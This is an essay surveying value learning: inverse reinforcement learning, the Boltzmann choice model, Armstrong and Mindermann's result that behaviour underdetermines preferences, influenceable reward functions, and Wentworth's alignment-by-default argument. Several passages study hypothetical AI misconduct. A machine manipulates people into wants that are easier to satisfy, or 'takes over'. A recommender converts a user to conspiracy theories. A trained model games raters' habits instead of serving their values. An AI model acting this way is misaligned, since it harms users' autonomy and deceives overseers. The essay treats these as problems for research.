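# Building a model of humans as agents into value learning, or waiting for one to emerge

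## What does it mean to give a machine a built-in model of people as agents?

Value learning is the project of getting a machine to learn what people want from evidence, instead of writing it down by hand. It arose because goals simple enough to write down tend to leave out something that matters. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an early proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, and then build a machine that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. The easiest way to score well on that goal is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic figures that smile. Patching the rule (the faces must belong to real people, nobody may drug them) blocks one bad solution, but the machine then takes the next easiest one. Soares compares the problem with recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out cats, but programmers can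 train a system on examples until it recognises them well, and value learning applies the same indirect approach to goals.

A standard formal version is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it, and searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is the best possible. Because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, they suggested a rule of thumb for choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly.

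The learner should help the person get what they want, rather than adopt the inferred reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. The robot's goal should then be for the person to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself. To make that inference, the robot needs a model of the person, meaning an assumption about how wanting coffee leads to the person's movements. Observing the kitchen does not supply this model, so somebody or something else has to provide it.

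### One person, two kinds of description

Suppose a person chooses between cake and fruit every evening and, over many evenings, picks cake 73% of the time. A machine that watches these choices can describe the person in more than one way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, first in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where his main example was a chess computer, and again in *True Believers* (1981). From the physical stance, an observer works out the system's physical state and applies the laws of nature. For a person reaching for food, this means tracing nerve signals until the hand moves toward a plate. From the design stance, the observer skips the physical detail and assumes that each part does its job, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. A physiologist takes this stance when predicting that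 a person who missed lunch will have a larger appetite. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the person as a rational agent, works out what such an agent ought to believe and want in that situation, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. If the person believes there is cake in the kitchen and wants cake more than fruit, they will probably take the cake. Dennett thought the choice of stance was a practical matter, but held that how well the intentional stance works on a given system is an objective fact.

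The intentional stance produces an agent-level model, which describes a person in terms of beliefs, desires and choices. A mechanistic model predicts behaviour from causes or statistical patterns, and no part of it represents what the person wants. The physical stance gives a mechanistic model of the cake-eater, and the design stance usually does too. The bare forecast "cake, 73%" is also mechanistic, as is a statistical model that relates the choice to hours of sleep, blood sugar and which plate is nearer.

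A mechanistic model may predict a person's choice tomorrow very well, but it doesn't give a machine meant to help that person a goal. The forecast alone doesn't show whether the person would be glad to find cake on the table or relieved to find that there was none left in the house. An agent-level model at least includes an answer, though it may be wrong.

### The cake formula

The assumption that people always act optimally fits the cake-eater badly. If tastes hold steady, an optimal chooser who prefers cake to fruit takes cake every evening, so a split of 73 to 27 can only mean that the person likes both equally. Later methods therefore model people's choices as noisy rather than optimal.

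The usual noisy chooser follows Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form: the probability of an option is its own exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options on offer. Write r(cake) and r(fruit) for the two rewards. Then

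P(cake) = exp(β·r(cake)) / [exp(β·r(cake)) + exp(β·r(fruit))],

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(cake)) gives

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ = r(cake) − r(fruit) is how much more the person wants cake. The number β, which the literature calls the rationality parameter, sets how reliably choices follow wants. At β = 0 the person might as well toss a coin. As β grows without limit the person always takes the better option, however slight the advantage. Since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, the cake-eater's record gives βΔ = 1. A product of 2 would mean cake on 88% of evenings, and a product of 3 would mean 95%.

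Only the product shows in the choices. A person with Δ = 10 and β = 0.1 has a strong craving and chooses carelessly; a person with Δ = 0.1 and β = 10 has a faint preference and chooses with great care. Both take cake 73% of the time. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, nobody can estimate β without a calibration reward function, which amounts to having some choices where the experimenter already knows what the person wants. (This is a mild case of a more general result, that behaviour alone does not determine preferences.)

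In practice the designers usually choose β in advance, and the learner infers the reward using Bayes's rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose β = 1 and the learner starts with even odds that the person prefers cake (Δ = 1) or prefers fruit by the same amount (Δ = −1). The person chooses cake on a given evening with probability 0.73 if they prefer cake and 0.27 if they prefer fruit, so each choice of cake multiplies the odds that they prefer cake by about 2.7. Each choice of fruit divides those odds by the same amount. After a week of five cakes and two fruits, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the person prefers cake.

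Jeon and colleagues also apply this recipe to behaviour that hardly looks like choosing, provided that the designers can name the person's options and translate each into something the machine might do. When a person switches a robot off, for instance, the options were to switch it off or to leave it alone. Switching it off translates into the robot doing whatever it had done so far and then standing still, and leaving it alone translates into the robot doing whatever it was about to do. The robot can then infer that the person probably preferred that it stand still.

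The same formula is used to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Boltzmann formula as the standard model of the human in this work, with β typically held constant across annotators and comparisons. A constant β treats every departure from the person's real preferences as random noise of the same strength, but real biases push repeatedly in one direction. If the cake-eater takes cake whenever it is at the front of the fridge, the formula cannot represent that effect, and the learner will attribute it to a liking for cake.

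People keep using this model partly because it is easy to compute with and partly because it has some respectable derivations. Jeon and colleagues derive it by supposing that a person gets, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward, and then assuming as little else as possible about the choices. A larger distance gives a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges these advantages but mentions random-utility models as an equally plausible picture of noisy choice. In those models, the person chooses the best option, but the values they place on the options vary from one occasion to the next. The paper also argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models of limited rationality.

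### Who supplies the human model

A capable learner has a world model, which represents and predicts its surroundings, including people. The essay *the artificial intentional stance* uses the name native ontology for the world model that best fits a learner's data. More exactly, it is the set of concepts that this model uses. One learner's native ontology might contain "person", "cake" and "wants", while another's might contain only glucose levels, reflected light and the motion of hands.

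The difference matters because designers have to attach goals to something inside the learner, and the concepts there can change. Soares illustrates this with a machine whose only task is to make diamond. Its programmers label training examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's world model. Later the machine learns nuclear physics, and its world model is then built from protons, neutrons and electrons, with no basic object for an atom. The tool finds no carbon, even though the world holds as much diamond as before, so the machine rates nearly every outcome as equally good.

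Human wants are harder to connect to a machine's model of the world than diamond is. *The artificial intentional stance* argues that it isn't enough to let a machine model the world as best it can and then add a special rule that one object, the person, has desires. Wanting to eat cake involves the concepts "eat" and "cake" as well as "want", and all three belong to a human-scale model of the world. A machine that models the person as an agent but the cake as a quantity of fat and sugar still lacks a usable description of what the person wants.

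An imposed human model is an agent-level model that the designers specify and the learner may fill in but not discard. In the cake example, the designers fix the formula and the value of β, and the learner fills in Δ. An emergent human model is whatever description of people a learner forms on its own because it helps prediction. A language model trained only to continue text is close to this case. Its designers never build in the idea that people have desires, but they may hope that the prompt "What does the human want?" will draw on some internal description that includes desires. Whether strong predictors form such a description is disputed.

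Most real systems fall somewhere between these ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the network that assigns rewards usually starts out as a language model, with whatever it has learned about people from text, while the developers specify the formula that connects rewards to comparisons. Horter and colleagues keep the form of that formula but use a language model to help decide how far to trust each human judgment. The model estimates how likely it is that a given comparison reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower β for the suspect ones so that those comparisons count for less.

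Three designs put the fixed part in quite different places. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the first, the assistance game, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a two-player game in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. The designers fix a formula for how the person chooses actions, often the Boltzmann formula, so that the machine can treat those actions as evidence about the reward.

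*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises Armstrong's agenda, which collects partial preferences and combines them level by level into a single scoring of possible world histories. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes, inside their own mental model, between two situations that differ in one respect. The designers define both what counts as a preference and how to add many of them up.

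*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes letting a model form its own concepts during training. The designers would then use interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's inner workings) to find the concept that matches their target, such as what the user intends, and point the model's internal search for plans at that concept. They would specify only a criterion for the concept, and rely on training to produce one that meets it.

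All three designs face the risk of mechanistic re-description, the replacement of an agent-level model by a mechanistic one as a learner gains data and computing power. Soares describes a machine that at first models its operator as a simple reward function, and later as a changing part of the world made of cells, which are made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. The method for identifying the operator's preferences has to keep working throughout this change. A learner might come to predict the cake-eater's choice each evening from sleep, blood sugar and the position of the plates, without representing a desire for cake at all. The built-in model may then be wrong because it fits the evidence poorly. The machine may ignore that model and plan from its better predictions instead. Or, if its score depends on satisfying the cake-eater's preferences, the machine may exploit the model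 by making the cake-eater easier to satisfy.

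## Why can observation not settle which human model is right, and who then chooses?

To allow for a habit of taking whatever is at the front of the fridge, designers can add a habit term b to the cake formula. If the cake is always in front, the formula becomes

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βΔ + b))).

A record of 73% cake now requires βΔ + b = 1. With β = 1, one solution is Δ = 1 and b = 0: the person likes cake better and has no habit. Another is Δ = −1 and b = 2: the person would rather have fruit, and a strong habit pulls them toward cake. Both predict cake on exactly 73% of evenings. (So does Δ = 0 and b = 1, which describes someone who doesn't care what they eat and reaches for the nearest plate.)

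Without the habit term, a week of five cakes and two fruits moved the odds to about 20 to 1 that the person prefers cake. With it, each choice has the same probability whether the person is a cake-lover or a fruit-lover with a habit, so the odds between the two don't change, however long the person is observed. Observing more evenings gives a more precise estimate of the sum βΔ + b, but doesn't show how to divide it between the two terms. The division matters because a machine choosing one dessert for the person should bring cake to the cake-lover and fruit to the fruit-lover.

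Moving the fruit to the front can rule out the cake-lover, but it can't show that habit is the right explanation. The cake-lover without a habit still takes cake 73% of the time. The fruit-lover's habit now favors fruit, so the total becomes −1 − 2 = −3 and the rate of taking cake drops to about 5%. An observed rate of 5% would fit equally well if the person had no habit, preferred fruit by 1, and put a value of 2 on not having to reach to the back of the fridge. That explanation also predicts 73% before the move and 5% after it. When cake is in front, taking it is a mistake that a helpful machine might prevent if the cause is habit, but a sensible trade that the machine should leave alone if the person is avoiding the reach.

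### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents the person's wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including skill, habit, forgetfulness and bias. Formally, p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

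Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the machine has the best possible evidence, which is full knowledge of π and of how the world responds to actions. It can already predict everything the person will do, so it would learn nothing more by watching them.

Their first theorem takes one line to prove. Any reward function, such as a desire to be cold and hungry, can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The pair is compatible with π, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. This can lead to large regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. For every policy the machine might follow, some reward function it can't exclude gives a regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

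Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations among those that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why this fails here. They begin with three pairs that fit anyone's behaviour.

The indifferent pair combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything, so this person wants nothing. The fully rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This person never makes mistakes, so if they leave their keys on the train, they wanted to leave them there. The anti-rational pair gives the person's actual actions a reward of −1 and all others 0, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

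These pairs are useless as guides to what anyone wants, but they are simple as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A program that generates the shortest compatible pair needs only a few extra lines to apply the planner to the reward function and output π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the one for that pair. A few more lines then turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs ("ignore the input and return π", for example). Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the shortest compatible pair.

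More worryingly, the same reasoning shows that the correct description of the person, (p, R), has almost the same length as its exact reverse, (−p, −R). The planner −p treats any reward function the way p would treat its opposite, so −p applied to −R also gives π.

### How much the theorem assumes, and whether it can be escaped

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could devise a language in which the correct pair is the single character "0" and every other pair runs to thousands of pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a reasonable language have short programs for a few basic operations, such as negating a pair or wrapping a policy in a planner. This seems fair, since a language that made the right answer short would already contain the right answer.

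The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum length. The claim that the correct pair is much longer is still a conjecture, supported by the informal argument that it has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A faithful planner would have to include how strong that effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of thought about human rationality have produced no simple recipe for working out what people want from how they behave.

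This is the weakest part of the paper. The shortest available explanation can still be very complicated, and that is what we would expect if people really are built from something like wants and something like a planner. The argument may also prove too much, because a critic can apply it to physics. Suppose the universe begins as an empty void and the only law of nature is a full list of everything that ever happens. That theory is at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories.

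*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a rival to general relativity that makes identical predictions. No data will ever change the relative odds of the two theories, but this doesn't matter in practice, because physicists can use either one to make predictions. A value learner, however, needs R for its own sake, and the predictions leave R open. The reversed pair remains possible even if the conjecture is false. If the two minus signs add five bits and the machine's prior halves with each extra bit, the machine starts with odds of 32 to 1 that the person wants what they appear to want, and no evidence from behaviour will ever improve those odds. That leaves a 1 in 33 chance of working toward the exact opposite of the person's wishes, which is a large risk for a powerful machine.

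Adjusting the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the measure also penalises long running times, the indifferent pair still does well, because its planner doesn't use the reward function and so runs about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex excludes the three named pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest. It is less clear whether the result carries over to machine learning in practice. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the proof is specific to program length and only suggests that regularisation, the family of methods that keep trained models simple, would fail too.

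A commenter on the informal version described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife, and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. That observation rules out the anti-rational reading only if we already know that the sandwich was the better outcome. Armstrong replied that each such judgement removes some wrong reward functions but leaves a great many others that are simpler than the right one, so supplying enough judgements amounts to writing the reward function by hand. The commenter disagreed, and proposed scoring candidate pairs partly on how well the reward function alone predicts behaviour. That might work reasonably well, but it assumes that people mostly do what is good for them. This is a normative assumption, meaning a claim about what counts as a preference that no observation could settle.

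A commenter called Veedrac raised a deeper objection. Veedrac accepted that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary, but compared them with the numbers on a thermometer. Temperatures can be numbered upward or downward, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, yet some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac argued that a person in agony likewise really is in a state they dislike, and that an observer who fully understood minds would know it. Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues instead that an agent's preferences are an interpretation made by observers, not a fact about the world. One interpretation comes easily to people because they share evolved machinery for empathy, which developed alongside their own goals and so also helps them predict each other. A machine without it could predict everybody perfectly and conclude that humans are fully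 rational, and Armstrong writes that "It would not be wrong."

Armstrong's answer doesn't fully deal with the thermometer, because if liking is a physical state, looking inside the head might reveal what behaviour conceals. An appendix to the 2018 paper gives an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand beats hers, though Bob has been betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice ran on readable code, we could tell which she had, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they were good, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call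 when they were bad. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the variables must mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

### Strict models and forgiving models

In practice, designers get past the theorem by making an assumption. If they set b to zero, they can infer from the cake-eater's record that Δ = 1. But making a human model more psychologically realistic tends to make its answers about values less clear.

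A strict model of humans might assume that people always choose what is best for themselves. A machine that uses this model to learn from real behaviour has to explain why people buy lottery tickets, drive without seatbelts and fall for advertisements. It can't treat these choices as mistakes, so it must conclude that people value lottery tickets in themselves, and perhaps that a good future contains many of them. If humanity isn't doing all it can to ensure its own survival, the machine must infer that survival doesn't matter much to people.

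A model of humans can allow for laziness, bias and poor foresight. Each allowance works like the habit term in the cake formula, because it lets the machine attribute a choice to something other than a want. The more allowances the model includes, the less a person's behaviour narrows down what they want. Designers would also like to guarantee that the machine would eventually infer people's values correctly if people worked as the model assumes, but even fairly modest allowances for bias can make that guarantee fail.

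*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the strict model at length but grants that economics has had enormous success by treating people as if they maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. The model may also fit lottery players, since a ticket may be a reasonable purchase for someone who enjoys a week of imagining what they would do with the money. But ticket sales alone can't show whether buyers are paying for that enjoyment or misjudging the odds. Anyone who concludes that they are paying for the enjoyment is relying on a view about what it makes sense for a person to want.

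People make such judgements all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. But they also cite work from 1984 that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In a 1974 study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A machine that defers to human judgement about what is a bias therefore has to choose whose judgement to use, and whether to use the one they give before or after hearing opposing arguments.

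*Beyond Preferences* proposes a principle that would help choose between these models. The principle, resource rationality, is that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. Acting from habit, for example, avoids the effort of planning. A machine that expects errors of this kind doesn't have to rely on a list of known biases, which may be incomplete, and it can give more weight to choices people make after long deliberation. If the cake-eater grabs cake when hurried but picks fruit whenever they stop to think, the machine would favor Δ = −1 with a habit. The reversed pair also becomes less plausible, because someone with limited mental effort is unlikely to use it to find the worst option.

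*Beyond Preferences* cautiously suggests that this may avoid the problem with simplicity. It is probably the best general-purpose assumption available, but it's still an assumption. Deliberation leads some people to choices they later regret, and there are pleasures that nobody would choose after careful thought. Armstrong and Mindermann also question a related idea, that biases are optimal for the environment in which humans evolved. Inferring what people want from that idea assumes that human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selected for, and they aren't.

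### Whose wants, and when

So far we have assumed that the person's wants stay fixed, but Armstrong's informal version also describes a small machine whose wants may change. It presses one button repeatedly until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a different button, and it changes back if the observer presses the switch again. Even though we know the whole program, there are at least three ways to describe what the machine wants. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch is a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want the second pressed, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or it may always do what it wants, and the switch changes what that is.

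The choice between these readings matters a great deal once the learner can operate the switch. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that is nearly sure of a person's real reward function but gives a small probability to the person's new wants being the ones that count after manipulation. The machine can choose which wants to instil, so if it finds some that are very easy to satisfy and reduce the original reward only slightly, manipulation has the higher expected reward. If the person is not fully rational to begin with, the machine can always gain by taking over, even if only to make them pursue their original goals more competently.

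*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for such cases. It replaces the single reward function with one for each cognitive state the person could be in, and the machine's actions can influence which state comes next. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

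In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing at +100. If the system keeps showing them, the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises this sum therefore does best by converting him over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time implicitly use this objective.

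They compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count:

| Rule | What the machine maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment as the person rates it at that moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | Everything as the person rates it at the end | Ignores earlier objections entirely |
| Initial | Everything as the person rated it at the start | Can lock in wants that the person would have outgrown |
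| Natural shifts | Ratings the person would have come to without the machine | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time ratings, provided the machine leaves the person's development unchanged | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic | Only the next step | Can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Ratings from one reward function that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
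| ParetoUD | Outcomes no worse than inaction by any reward function the person could have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The initial rule, under which a machine serves only what the person wanted at the start, can keep someone in a life he hates. The rule sounds safest because such a machine seems to have no incentive to influence the person, but Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, though he knows it won't make him happy, and once he becomes one he hates it. A machine following his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every day at −10.

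Their own proposal, ParetoUD, is attractive because it does no harm by the standards of any self the person could become. But for Bob it permits only doing nothing, since the Bob who believes the conspiracy theories and the Bob who dreads believing them disagree about every other action. They admit this, and suggest that if no action is acceptable to all of a person's possible selves, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

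The intuition that the manipulated Bob doesn't count depends on the story told about him. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. A similar change of mind might come from education or therapy, and the numbers don't distinguish these from manipulation. Their examples are tiny, and their framework assumes that the machine knows every reward function and how each one changes. They see that assumption as strengthening their conclusion, because the disagreement remains even with complete knowledge of what a person would want in every state. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count, and a machine might learn to make trade-offs that are acceptable if not optimal.

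Later work gives evidence of how much people change over short periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants, who had each completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

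The Boltzmann formula predicts some of this, since close calls should come out differently on different days. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Fixed wants plus constant noise wouldn't produce that. Some participants seemed to settle on fewer considerations as they went along, which could be reflection or boredom. Others varied with no visible pattern. An AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based on choices alone are poorly equipped to tell them apart.

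*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws a broader lesson from this kind of difficulty. If we test a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. That test would count Bob as satisfied even if he had been fully converted.

### Asking people how they want to be understood

Since observation cannot settle which human model is right, one candidate to choose it is the people being modelled. Charlie Steiner develops this idea in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. The final essay, *Goodhart*, rejects the search for a person's True Values. A person is a physical system, and more than one account of their wants may fit it acceptably. Designers should then choose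 between accounts by learning how people want to be modelled, and the essay counts it as bad behaviour if a machine models people in ways they would disapprove of.

For the cake-eater, this might be ordinary. The person says, "When I grab whatever's in front, don't take that as what I want," and the machine treats the tendency to take the front plate as habit. In a hard case, the machine would respect a person's wish that it not describe their faith as a coping mechanism, or that it treat their addiction as an illness rather than a preference.

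The objection is that this is circular. To learn how people want to be modelled, a machine must interpret what they say and do, which already requires a model of them. The request about the front plate is itself behaviour and so part of the policy π, and a sufficiently perverse planner can account for it as easily as for the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

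*Goodhart* accepts this circularity. It argues that people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way and need no deeper justification for wanting it. That is a fair reply to someone who demands foundations, since nobody learned to understand other people by starting from foundations either. It is less satisfying as engineering, because designers must still supply a starting model, and two different starting models could interpret the same requests differently, so that each could appear confirmed by its own interpretation. The essay's list of unsolved problems includes how simple the starting model can be and how to turn people's wishes about being modelled into changes in the learning procedure.

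The view also implies that a machine should be wary of steering the world into very strange circumstances. Different reasonable accounts of a person's wants mostly agree in familiar circumstances but disagree in very strange ones. Steiner thinks that talk of human preferences stops making sense in those situations, and that there is no hidden paradise to find among them. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if machines are inventing new technologies, so avoiding unfamiliar circumstances may not be possible.

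An earlier essay, *The AI is the model*, explains why Steiner doesn't expect to extract human values as a separate object that designers could plug into a planner. A full scoring of possible histories would be too large to build or use. Armstrong agrees that preferences are underdetermined but is more willing to construct an explicit scoring from partial preferences with existing tools.

### Preferences as something people construct

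Both Armstrong and Steiner still put wants, under some interpretation, at the centre. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is the wrong place to start. A preference ranks one option above another but omits the reason. People rank things by applying richer concepts such as health, honesty or beauty, and they often work out the ranking on the spot. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where they can, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

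For the cake-eater, Δ would then result from liking the taste, worrying about their health and perhaps having promised their daughter to eat better. A machine with this information could make a sensible guess about a frozen yoghurt it has never seen them choose, which it could not do from Δ alone.

A defender of preferences can answer that a good enough utility function, a score for how desirable each outcome is, can capture all of this. It can include promises, health and even the wish to become a different sort of person if it ranks entire histories and not just single moments. *Beyond Preferences* accepts part of this but points out a drawback. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted utility function can explain the purchases by a taste for apples, or by giving a value of one to exactly that sequence. The second explanation is the same as the fully rational pair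 from Armstrong and Mindermann.

The paper then argues that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants or pretend that hard choices are easy. It leaves room for people's values to change without manipulating them, and it considers other people's interests. *Beyond Preferences* observes that developers already work this way to some extent. The people who compare chatbot answers for training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally would like to receive it.

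This handles Bob's case better than adding up his ratings does, since a good assistant wouldn't convert him to conspiracy theories, however pleased he would be afterwards. But it doesn't solve the original problem. According to the paper, assistants would still have to learn each user's preferences. An assistant that respects the cake-eater's values must still decide whether eating the cake expresses them, and the theorem applies to that decision too.

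It also raises the question of who sets the standards. *Beyond Preferences* proposes that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on them. They might not agree, or the negotiation might be unfair, but skipping it is not neutral, because a developer who sets b to zero, holds β constant, or writes the instructions for the people who compare answers has already decided what counts as a mistake and what counts as a wish.

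## Would a strong predictor come to see people as agents without being told?

Designers would face fewer of these choices if a learner trained only to predict people came on its own to describe them in terms of beliefs and desires. They would still have to decide whose wants count, but they could start from the representation of people's wants that the learner already had. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a learner is likely to develop such a representation, and he assigns probabilities to the steps of his argument.

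### Why limited computing power might produce wants

Wentworth starts with an unlimited learner that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values. In one sense the simulation contains those values, just as their bodies do. But nobody could use the values as a goal without knowing which pattern of molecules corresponds to them. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding. For the cake-eater, it would be a possibly enormous rule for computing Δ from the positions of molecules.

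A molecular simulation of a forest likewise has no object called "tree", yet researchers have found many networks, trained only for prediction, in which a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a high-level concept that many different learners would form because it summarises what matters for prediction at a distance. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no detectable difference to anything far away, because the random motion of the air swamps its effect. A learner with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it uses the summary instead.

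Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason, and that values are one part of the summary, as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He thinks this holds even if human values are a jumble of rules of thumb left over from evolution, because trees are also a jumble left over from evolution and networks still learn a simple concept of them.

On this basis Wentworth estimated a probability of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Wentworth narrowed the claim in a later comment, saying that the 70% covered the general hypothesis about natural abstractions together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. Wentworth had by then raised that figure to at least 85%, but was less sure that values themselves are a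 natural abstraction, mainly because they vary so much between distant cultures.

A predictor might have excellent concepts of cake, health and promises to daughters but no simple representation of how much a particular person values each of them. That difference matters a lot for value learning.

Even the original 70% covered only the first step. To get a machine that pursues human values, developers would then have to train it on data about what people want, which is always an imperfect proxy. The machine could score well either by using the concept of human values it already has or by modelling the process that produced the data, such as the habits of the people who rate its answers. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough for the first method to work but too noisy to reveal the second, and concedes that no level of data quality may meet both conditions. Although Wentworth makes the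 best-developed case for waiting, he expected it to fail. He put the chance of success at 10–20% given a simple embedding, and the chance for the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

### Goals as a cheap forecast

A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gave a more direct reason to expect a predictor to represent people's desires. People pursue goals consistently enough that treating them as goal-seekers is a computationally efficient way to predict them. Suppose the cake-eater comes home and finds the fridge empty. A predictor that represents a desire for cake can forecast a trip to the bakery or a call to a neighbour who bakes. A table that relates dessert choices to sleep and the position of the plates can't predict what happens next, because it has no row for an empty fridge.

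The commenter extends the argument to what people would value if they were more consistent or had thought harder. People often try to explain these values, and mostly fail. A predictor would better predict what they say if it had a clear idea of what they were trying to express. Similarly, anyone predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem does better if they know the right answer.

Another participant objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value, so there may be no coherent values to find. The commenter answered that a good predictor would represent both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. That seems right about prediction, but designers would still have to choose which values the system should serve, and good predictions wouldn't settle that choice. There are at least three candidates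 (what people pursue, what they profess, and what they would endorse on reflection). The commenter also saw little reason to expect the learner's own goals to resemble any of the three.

### The pull towards lower-level description

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner objects that prediction rewards the wrong level of detail. Human values appear only in a narrow zone of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, and a learner scored only on prediction is pushed toward a more detailed model than that. Steiner applies this to the shortcut of training a machine on sensory data and human-written text, then using words to pick out the concepts we want. Steiner expects that, with enough resources, the machine will encode the world differently from us and so extend our words to new cases differently.

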